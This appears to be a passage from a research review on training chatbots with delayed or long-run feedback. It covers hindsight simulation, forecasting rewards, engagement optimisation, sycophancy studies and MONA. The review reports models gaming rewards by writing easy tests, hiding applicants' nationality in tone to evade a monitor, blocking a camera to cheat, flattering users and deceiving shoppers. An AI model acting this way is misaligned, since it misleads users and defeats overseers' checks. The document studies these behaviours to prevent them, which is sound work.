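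The last row of the table tests the claim that the world model need not be very good. True utility fell by only 0.06 points when the policy's own, much weaker model replaced the 70B model. But the outcomes here are easy to predict, since that takes little more than checking whether a product has a certain feature. The result is weak evidence about world models that have to make harder predictions, such as how a change of career will turn out.

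### Did people do better with the retrained model?

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama 3 8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. They chose questions from a short menu, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who wanted to return it.

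| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. People's first ratings of the hindsight-trained model also correlated with how well those people had done, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other model.

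This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice, and that training on simulated hindsight can carry over to human customers. The purchases were imaginary, though, and the study took each person about five minutes. The outcome was also a single fact, whether the product had the required feature, and partial hindsight had supplied that kind of fact throughout training.

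### What the experiments leave open

That fact was available before the purchase, so a rater with the product details could have seen immediately that the chatbot was wrong. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight with immediate feedback from an uninformed rater, but not from an informed one. Their results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the later timing and how much from the better evidence. In a shop, a fact check might achieve the same improvement without a simulated purchase. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when the deciding fact doesn't exist yet at the time of the response.

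A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can still deceive users. In one reported case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $770 and one at $950, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 one met her requirement. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so she could not have learned from the outcome that she had overpaid by $180. Oracle hindsight would reveal this, but real customers seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

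All the training feedback came from one simulated rater, Llama 3.1 70B. To check it, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in eighteen. The majority choice also doesn't show how much people disagreed with each other.

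There is only slight evidence that the method reduces sycophancy. One benchmark measures how far a model's responses shift when the user's stated preferences change, and lower scores are better. Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The effect on invented facts was larger, with average accuracy on several tests rising from 0.44 to 0.50. This difference makes sense because the simulated shops penalized false claims about products but had no customers who wanted the chatbot to agree with their opinions. Both policies were small and old by 2026 standards, and a more capable model might find more gaps in what the rater sees.

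### Simulated students are harder to get right than simulated shops

Researchers have also used simulated outcomes to train tutors, rewarding them when a student can solve a problem after the lesson. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a language model plays the student. It answers the problem several times after the dialogue, and the tutor's reward is the share of correct answers. The tutor could earn this reward by telling the student the answer, because a test straight after the lesson can't distinguish a student who has understood from one who has copied. The researchers therefore add a second reward from several AI judges that assess the quality of the teaching. They expect that without it, the tutor would give many answers away.

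*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a similar combination, in which a simulated student predicts whether the next reply will be correct and GPT-4o grades the teaching. The trained tutor did better on predicted outcomes, but the researchers left tests with real students and outcomes beyond the dialogue to future work.

A tutor's simulated student has to read what the tutor wrote and react to it. Unlike in the shop, the outcome therefore depends on the response, so the policy may learn whatever works on that particular simulator. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors by rewarding them for the quality of the move a simulated student made after reading their guidance. A false explanation could therefore earn a good reward if the student found a good move in spite of it. Competitive chess players then rated the guidance without knowing which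 tutor had written it. A tutor trained with a purpose-built student simulator did better than one trained without reinforcement learning. When GPT-5.4 played the student, the tutor's guidance was less accurate than it had been without reinforcement learning, and had far more severe factual errors.

The problem also appears outside chess. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants trained with role-playing simulated users lost most comparisons with an assistant trained on single responses to real conversation histories, without a simulator. An assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator did as well as the one trained without a simulator. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) says that simulated students have trouble following well-known patterns of human learning, such as improvement slowing with practice,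 and that it is hard to know whether a tutor trained on them is reliable without checking the simulated students first.

### When real users rate later

Delay helps only if something informative happens in the meantime. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated language model responses and then rated them again about 44 hours later on average. Ratings changed mainly in particular conversations and on particular questions, most clearly on how much people trusted the response. In interviews, participants said they had changed their minds after running the model's code, trying out its ideas, or coming across a related message or article. Checking a response sometimes lowered people's opinion of it, but it could also confirm the first rating or leave them unsure.

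A user may also fail to recognise a bad outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average when users had acted on the model's advice in a way that went against their own values. A typical user sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. But thumbs-up were more common than average when users had adopted a false belief that the model had encouraged, although some of them had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

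The contrast results partly from the method, because the researchers identified harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Most users in the second group still held the belief, so they had no reason to rate the conversation badly, and delaying the rating would not by itself change that. A simulated outcome could help if the world model were more accurate than the user.

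### Learning from forecasts that have come true or failed

Forecasting offers real outcomes in large numbers and needs nobody's approval. The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

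(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't control the second part, and the first is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 95% scores 0.27. Training a policy to lower this score therefore doesn't reward it for expressing more confidence than the evidence supports.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained models on roughly 100,000 true-or-false questions about past events, some 90,000 of them synthetic. The models also received news articles published before the prediction date. A combination of seven training runs did best, with a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger models of the time. In simulated betting on the prediction market Polymarket, the forecasts made a $52 profit, a 10% return. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also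 trained on resolved outcomes, and its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed larger models without this training on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

In Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues' *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model has to find its own evidence by searching the web, reading pages and looking up financial data before it gives a probability. The whole process is rewarded using the Brier score. After training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, a model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. On 265 questions, that difference is too small to show which model is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 was no longer a leading model by the time of the comparison. Matching it at about 5% of the cost is still a substantial gain.

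These experiments avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known. This risks leaks, because a single article written after the event can reveal the result. Afifi and colleagues use several layers of filters to exclude anything published after a question's cut-off date.

### What does waiting cost?

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that waits for the outcome before updating the policy. At eight o'clock each evening, it collects questions that should resolve the next day. The policy makes its forecasts, and the system stores them along with the steps that led to them. A day later, the system looks up the results, fills in the missing rewards and updates the policy. It discards questions whose results are late, which can happen even after the event is over if the website that reports them has not been updated.

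Even in this favourable case, each batch takes a day, whereas a reward model can score a response as soon as the policy has written it. If the result takes six months, the developer will be scoring responses from a model that has since changed a great deal, whereas PPO is designed to learn from the current policy's output. Discarding unresolved questions also biases training towards questions that resolve quickly. But waiting longer lowers the error bound. If one step is one day and γ is 0.9, reducing the possible error to 0.05 takes about seven weeks.

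Outcome feedback is even harder to collect for advice, because the advice changes what happens. Eight forecasts of an election can all be scored against one result, but a user who receives eight suggestions about her career can follow only one, and nobody finds out what the others would have done. Comparing the suggestions requires either a simulation or a large group of people who receive different advice at random.

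Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial of the second kind with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned for a follow-up survey two to three weeks later, and three quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better or worse than the control group's. This would be a very weak training signal, because it took weeks to obtain one outcome per person, and that outcome barely distinguished advice about a serious problem from a chat about hobbies, let alone one good suggestion from another. An ordinary product would lose many more people before the follow-up. *Who's in Charge?* notes that users who regret acting on a model's advice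 may never come back to say so.

Real outcomes are therefore most useful as a reward when they arrive within days, leave a public or automatic record, and depend mainly on the response. Forecasts of dated events, bookings, code that somebody runs, and purchases with a stated requirement all fit this description. The outcomes of medical and career advice matter far more, but they come late and depend on much besides the advice. Much of what people ask for, such as poems and other open-ended writing, has no outcome of this kind because no later event shows whether the response was good.

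## Does rewarding long-run satisfaction give a model more reason to influence people?

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In its announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". But a model can raise a person's satisfaction over several months either by serving her better or by changing what satisfies her, and a developer who measures only satisfaction can't tell which happened.

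### What OpenAI has disclosed

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It expects people whom ChatGPT helps to keep subscribing. It says it has "changed how we use feedback" since the April update and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

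These statements describe how OpenAI judges its product, which may differ from how it trains its models. OpenAI does not disclose in either post whether return visits or later satisfaction are part of the reward, how much weight they have, or how long a period they cover. It also does not explain whether it asks users about their satisfaction later or infers it from their behaviour.

The details matter because the possible measures can give conflicting results. Someone who sorts out her tax return in one conversation may have no reason to come back for a year, while a lonely person may come back every night and be no less lonely. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, writing that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. In August it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

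### An experiment with return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports a company's experiment on bringing users back to its app, Chai, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained further on novels and other literature. For every message, it wrote four possible replies, and a much smaller reward model chose the one the user would see. This method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so it is a milder intervention than reinforcement learning.

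The researchers didn't ask anyone to label the training data. They took the labels from what earlier users had done after each reply, such as continuing the conversation or pressing a button to get a different reply. They then gave separate groups of new users different versions of the chatbot for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
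|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last version would have raised the number to about 130. The day 30 figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two versions may not really differ.

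The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on bringing people back, which supports OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits. However, the reward models were all trained to predict users' immediate reactions rather than return visits, and using those predictions to choose replies still brought more users back a month later. A developer who switches from rewarding immediate reactions to rewarding return visits may therefore still reward many of the same qualities.

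Users' behaviour also depends on things other than what the reply says. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. The researchers took engagement as their goal, and none of the measures they propose would show whether users were better off. The paper also has placeholders where a few figures should be, and its chatbot is primitive by 2026 standards. It does explain why a developer might prefer to train on a prediction of return visits. Measuring actual return visits on day 30 means giving the same users the same chatbot for a month, which the researchers call challenging and expensive.

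### Would people return to a model that flatters them?

The shopper who took $300 to buy a $320 washing machine has a reason not to trust the chatbot again. If she stays away, a reward for return visits will penalize the false confirmation. The reward can't do this if she never discovers that the advice was bad.

Advice about personal conflicts is a likely case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%, because the accompanying chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. The wording suggests a relative increase, which would put the rate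 at about 58%. The headline figure, that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is probably also in percentage points, because it seems to include a set of cases where the human rate was zero, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero.

Those cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On the advice requests, this left about 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model, so the 87% is a share of the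 clear replies, not of all replies.

The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. How people react to flattery is less likely to have changed.

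The researchers studied those reactions in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower their answers were with the sycophantic model:

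| Answer | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would use this source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the experiment with real conflicts, participants' belief that they were in the right was about 25% higher with the sycophantic model, and their willingness to make amends was about 10% lower. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and honesty. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain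 the difference. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't make them less susceptible to its influence.

In all three experiments, the estimated effect on people's intention to return was slightly larger than the effect on their rating of the response. If people act on those intentions, a reward for return visits would favour sycophancy about as much as an immediate rating does. However, Cheng and colleagues asked about the intention straight after the conversation and did not track who came back.

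The researchers also compared a model that approved of users with one that disapproved of them. Some participants may have disliked being condemned, and tactful, balanced advice might have done better. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The effects are good evidence that the model's verdict changes people's judgement, but they don't show how much users would prefer flattery to good advice.

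Waiting would not necessarily correct the ratings, as with the Claude users who still held false beliefs. Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister, and the model tells her she was right to stop calling. If the sister then stays away too, the user may take this as proof that the model understood the situation.

### When it pays to change what someone wants

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward for a given action in a given situation stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. In their model, the reward also depends on the person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. If the person judges each step as she feels at the time, the total over H steps is

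total reward = R(θ₀, s₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, s₁, a₁) + … + R(θ_{H−1}, s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}),

where θ (theta) is her cognitive state, s is the situation and a is the system's action.

Suppose the user with the sister asks for advice today and again next week. At the moment she would rate frank advice 6 and flattery 5. Frank advice leaves her tastes as they are, but flattery gives her an appetite for more, so that next week she would rate flattery 10 and frank advice 2. The policy has four options:

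| Today, then next week | Today's rating | Next week's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, frank | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Frank, flattering | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Flattering, frank | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Flattering, flattering | 5 | 10 | 15 |

A policy that maximises only today's rating gives frank advice, because she would rate it 6 and flattery 5. A policy that maximises the total of both ratings flatters her both times. This is worse for her by her original standards, because she would have given the two flattering replies a total of 10 and two frank ones 12. The policy doesn't need a concept of manipulation to do this, since its actions affect her tastes and changing them earns more reward.

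Carroll and colleagues use a starker example, in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and gives it −100, but it turns him into a believer who gives every later one +100. The system's total is back to zero after two steps, and from the third step on, it has gained by converting him.

They also prove a more general result for a simple class of problems, in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without it, then influencing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. This is because the system loses reward only once to change the person, then gains reward repeatedly afterward. With the user and her sister, flattery loses 1 point today and gains 4 points in each later conversation, so the system comes out ahead after one later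 conversation. If flattery lost 20 points today, it would take six.

Asking people only at the end can make the problem worse. If OpenAI surveyed the user after the second conversation and she judged both by her new tastes, the two flattering replies would get 20 points and the two frank ones still 12. Flattery would score higher even in a single conversation, by 10 to 6, if she rated it after her tastes had changed. Carroll and colleagues consider this kind of objective even more permissive of influence than adding up ratings along the way, because it ignores what the person wanted at the start.

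A reward for return visits can create a similar incentive even if training treats each response separately, as standard RLHF does. If the reward for today's response is based on whether the user returns next week, it depends directly on how that response affected her.

#### When a longer view helps

A longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that shows clickbait. Each clickbait item gets more clicks than an honest recommendation would, so a system that optimizes only for the next click always shows clickbait. But clickbait gradually erodes users' trust in the recommendations, so a system that optimizes over a longer horizon does better by avoiding it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

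Clickbait makes its audience harder to please, so the damage shows up in later ratings, but it doesn't in the flattery example because the user becomes easier to please. Long-run satisfaction is therefore a better signal than immediate approval for faults that eventually annoy people, and possibly a worse one for faults that people learn to like. A longer horizon also lets a model learn forms of influence that take many steps, which a short-sighted policy would never learn.

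Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, looking for one that would avoid the problem. All of them either encouraged some undesirable influence or were too cautious to be very useful. For instance, judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns what he likes, the best policy by that standard is to keep him believing. A stricter rule accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

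Prohibiting all influence would also rule out good tutors and therapists, whose work is partly to change how people think. The mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since the numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a man who hates his first run and comes to love running. These small constructed problems show that an incentive to change people can exist, but not how strong it is in any real chatbot.

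### Separating the response from the rating

The earlier paper *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses actions that distort their own ratings. In its method, the policy independently chooses two actions in the same situation, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. The paper compares this with agents that always ask for feedback on the action they are taking, and with an agent that a separate detector penalises for tampering.

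Suppose a user would normally rate flattery 5 and frank advice 6, but receiving flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 2 points to whatever she rates next. If she rates the response she has just received, flattery beats frank advice by 7 to 6. Under decoupled approval, the response she receives is chosen separately from the one she rates. If half the responses she receives are flattering, her good mood adds an average of 1 point to her ratings of both kinds, so frank advice wins by 7 to 6.

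Decoupling works here because her mood raises both ratings equally. It would fail if flattery changed her tastes, as in the two-week example. After flattery she rates flattery 10 and frank advice 2, and otherwise 5 and 6. If she receives each half the time, flattery averages 7.5 and frank advice 4. Decoupling also requires her to judge a response she didn't receive as advice, and reading a flattering one might still please her. Decoupling is better suited to actions that interfere with the feedback system than to flattery in the text being rated.

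### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a method that avoids long-term rewards. They are concerned that a policy trained on later results may find a plan that scores well for reasons its overseers don't understand. Training is "myopic" because it considers only the reward for the current step, but the person or model giving that reward is asked to think ahead.

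Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

MONA chooses the one that maximises

reward now + overseer's approval now,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action led to. A policy can still learn to make useful preparations, but only those whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

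In the example of the two sisters, MONA would not count next week's 10 points for flattery when rewarding today's advice. Frank advice already earns a higher rating today, 6 points to 5, and an overseer who expected flattery to harm the user later could widen the gap. The policy would gain nothing by cultivating her taste for flattery.

#### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards also affected what the policy learned to do at earlier steps.

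In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI judge rewarded the model for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering all the cases the program had to handle. The model was then rewarded according to how many of those tests its program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, good-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, because it gained no reward at the test-writing step for making the tests easy.

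In the loan task, the same kind of model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

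The monitor may have had little to do with this. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The last setting was a simple grid in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, but the fully short-sighted program did not. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating within a range of planning lengths.

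The researchers designed all three settings to reward dishonest multi-step plans, and the two settings with language models had only two steps each. The experiments show that MONA can remove the incentive for such plans, but not how often the plans occur in ordinary training.

#### Foresight or hindsight?

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the fixed copy to make decisions that scored better. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. For future systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues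 would prefer an overseer who predicts results to one who observes them.

Ratings based on prediction can reward deception. In Liang and colleagues' shop experiments, customers who had not yet seen the outcome rewarded a chatbot for raising false hopes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA a policy has no incentive to control later rewards, but they accept that it can still gain by influencing its current approval, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. The choice between hindsight and prediction depends on which the model can manipulate more easily. A chatbot can't easily falsify a real receipt, so hindsight is a good basis for rating shopping advice. If the outcome is the user's own opinion of her quarrel with her sister, the model may have shaped that opinion, and an independent overseer's forecast may be more reliable.

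MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it isn't designed to maximise the total. This did no harm in the coding task, where the reward was faulty, but it would be a drawback where the reward is accurate, as in the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

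Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They also say it can't fix sycophancy within a single response. If a user rated flattery 7 today and frank advice 6, a short-sighted policy would flatter her unless the overseer's approval outweighed her rating. MONA removes the extra reward for making her want flattery next week, but the overseer still has to recognise flattery today.

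## What changes when a whole conversation or task is judged?

Trajectory-level feedback includes later results in the reward, while MONA leaves them out. Developers who use trajectory-level feedback can therefore reward replies whose value becomes clear only later, provided that the training method can determine how much each reply contributed. But they also accept the risk of the multi-step plans that worried Farquhar and colleagues.

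### A well-liked reply can spoil the conversation

Suppose the shopper has $500 for a washing machine and a dryer. At turn one, the model wrongly confirms that the washing machine will cost $300, and at turn two it agrees that she has $200 left. At turn three, she asks it to pick a dryer. Reply A recommends a well-reviewed one. Reply B asks whether the shop takes the second 20% off the original price or the reduced price.

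| Reply at turn three | Rating on the spot | What follows | Rating of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends a $195 dryer | 8 | She plans to buy both machines, which cost $515 | 2 |
| B: asks about the discount | 5 | She checks, the model corrects its sum, and they find a $175 dryer, for a total of $495 | 9 |

Raters who see only turn three have good reason to prefer A, because it answers the question, while B reopens a matter the shopper thought was settled. But those who read to the end and add up the bill prefer B.

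The two conversations are identical up to turn three, so the 7-point difference must come from what happened afterwards. Some of it may be luck, since the shopper might have asked about the discount herself after reply A. But if many pairs of conversations split at the same point, the luck averages out.

The policy learns much less from a single conversation and its label. The conversation rated 9, for example, includes the false confirmation at turn one, and a simple training method will reinforce that reply along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes such a method for mathematics problems, a version of GRPO in which every token of a solution receives the same reward. The policy can learn that the false confirmation lowers ratings only if it sometimes gives the right sum at turn one and those conversations get better ratings on average.

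### Comparing complete conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) models a conversation as a *Markov decision process*, the standard way to describe decisions that affect later ones. The *state* is the conversation so far, and the *action* is the model's next reply. The user's partly random answer then leads to the next state. After a set number of turns, a rater compares two complete conversations that began with the same prompt and chooses the better one, without rating individual replies.

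The method still needs a number for each turn, so it estimates

value of a reply = chance that the finished conversation beats another one − α × expected drift from the starting model over this and later turns.

The drift is the KL divergence from standard RLHF, and α sets its weight. A comparison policy generates the other conversation, starting from the original prompt rather than from the middle.

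Leaving the drift aside, suppose conversations continuing from reply A beat a fresh conversation 30% of the time, and those continuing from reply B 70% of the time. If the policy chooses A 80% of the time, its average chance of winning from turn three is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Reply B's chance is 0.32 above this average, so training makes it more likely. The average is below 0.5, the chance a policy has against itself from the start. That shortfall counts against the false confirmation at turn one, which led to this state.

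The algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), then sets

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × value),

where η is the size of the update and ∝ means "proportional to". Shani and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a *Nash equilibrium*. In this case, that is a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, after allowing for drift. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, MTPO doesn't assume that every conversation has a score, so it can handle a rater who prefers a first conversation to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The proof applies to problems small enough to list every state in a table. For language models, the researchers use a second network to estimate the values.

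#### The tutoring and car-selling tests

In the main test, Education Dialogue, a small language model from Google teaches a topic to another model that plays a student. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the lessons. The researchers tried two sizes of teacher and pitted the trained versions against each other in 1,000 lessons per comparison, again with Gemini Ultra as the judge:

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
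|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole lessons beats RLHF on single replies | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO variant beats RLHF on single replies | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO variant beats RLHF on whole lessons | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The first row best isolates the effect of what the judge sees, because both sides use RLHF. Judging whole lessons helped the smaller teacher only a little and the larger one a lot. The MTPO variant in the other rows generates lessons for comparison from a blend of the policy and the starting model, which keeps those lessons varied.

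Another baseline shows that judging complete conversations isn't enough if they become out of date. Before training began, Shani and colleagues took two possible replies, continued the lesson from each to the end, and had the judge compare the finished lessons. With a smaller judge, RLHF on these comparisons won only 48.5% of the time against RLHF on ordinary judgements of single replies. They suggest that the estimates become biased once the policy changes. For example, a clarifying question is more useful to a model that has learned to use the answer.

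The final judgement in Education Dialogue was still a form of approval. Gemini Ultra had instructions to look for qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear and enthusiastic explanation, so the wins don't show that a student would learn more. Because Gemini Ultra also supplied the training labels, its judgements can show whether training achieved its target, but they are weak evidence that the target was a good one.

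In the second test, a model sells cars and the final judgement is the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4. MTPO, trained only on which of two conversations had earned more, reached 57.1, so using comparisons instead of prices lost little information. Judging the whole conversation doesn't by itself protect the user, because in this test it rewards the model for getting the customer to pay more.

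### Two continuations from the same point

Standard RLHF has a further weakness in conversations. It usually trains the policy to write the last reply in a conversation from a dataset, where another model wrote the earlier replies. In use, the policy has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. Statisticians call this mismatch *covariate shift*.

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) address both this problem and credit assignment with a method called REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, then writes two replies. The simulation continues from each reply to the end, and a reward model scores the two complete conversations. Because the conversations share a beginning, the difference between their scores equals, on average, the difference in value between the two replies.

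Training then adjusts the policy so that

(1/η) × [ln(new / old probability of B) − ln(new / old probability of A)]

comes as close as possible to the score after B minus the score after A. If the shopper's two conversations scored 0.9 and 0.2 and η were 1, the target would be 0.7. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, the odds of choosing B over A should double, which would raise B's share from 20% to about 33%. The next round repeats the process with the updated policy. Unlike MTPO, REFUEL needs no second network to estimate values.

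The method depends on a simulated user because a real shopper who has read reply A can't return to turn three as if they hadn't read it.

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can do about as well as any policy whose conversations and replies the training data cover, if the adjustment fits the data well. REFUEL has no way to find good replies that the current policy almost never produces.

To test it, they trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the user and a ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of the scores. GPT-4 then compared 500 test conversations with those of the untrained model. The table shows how often each model won, in per cent:

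| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Same kind of regression, last turn only, own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| DPO, last turn only, dataset's history | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

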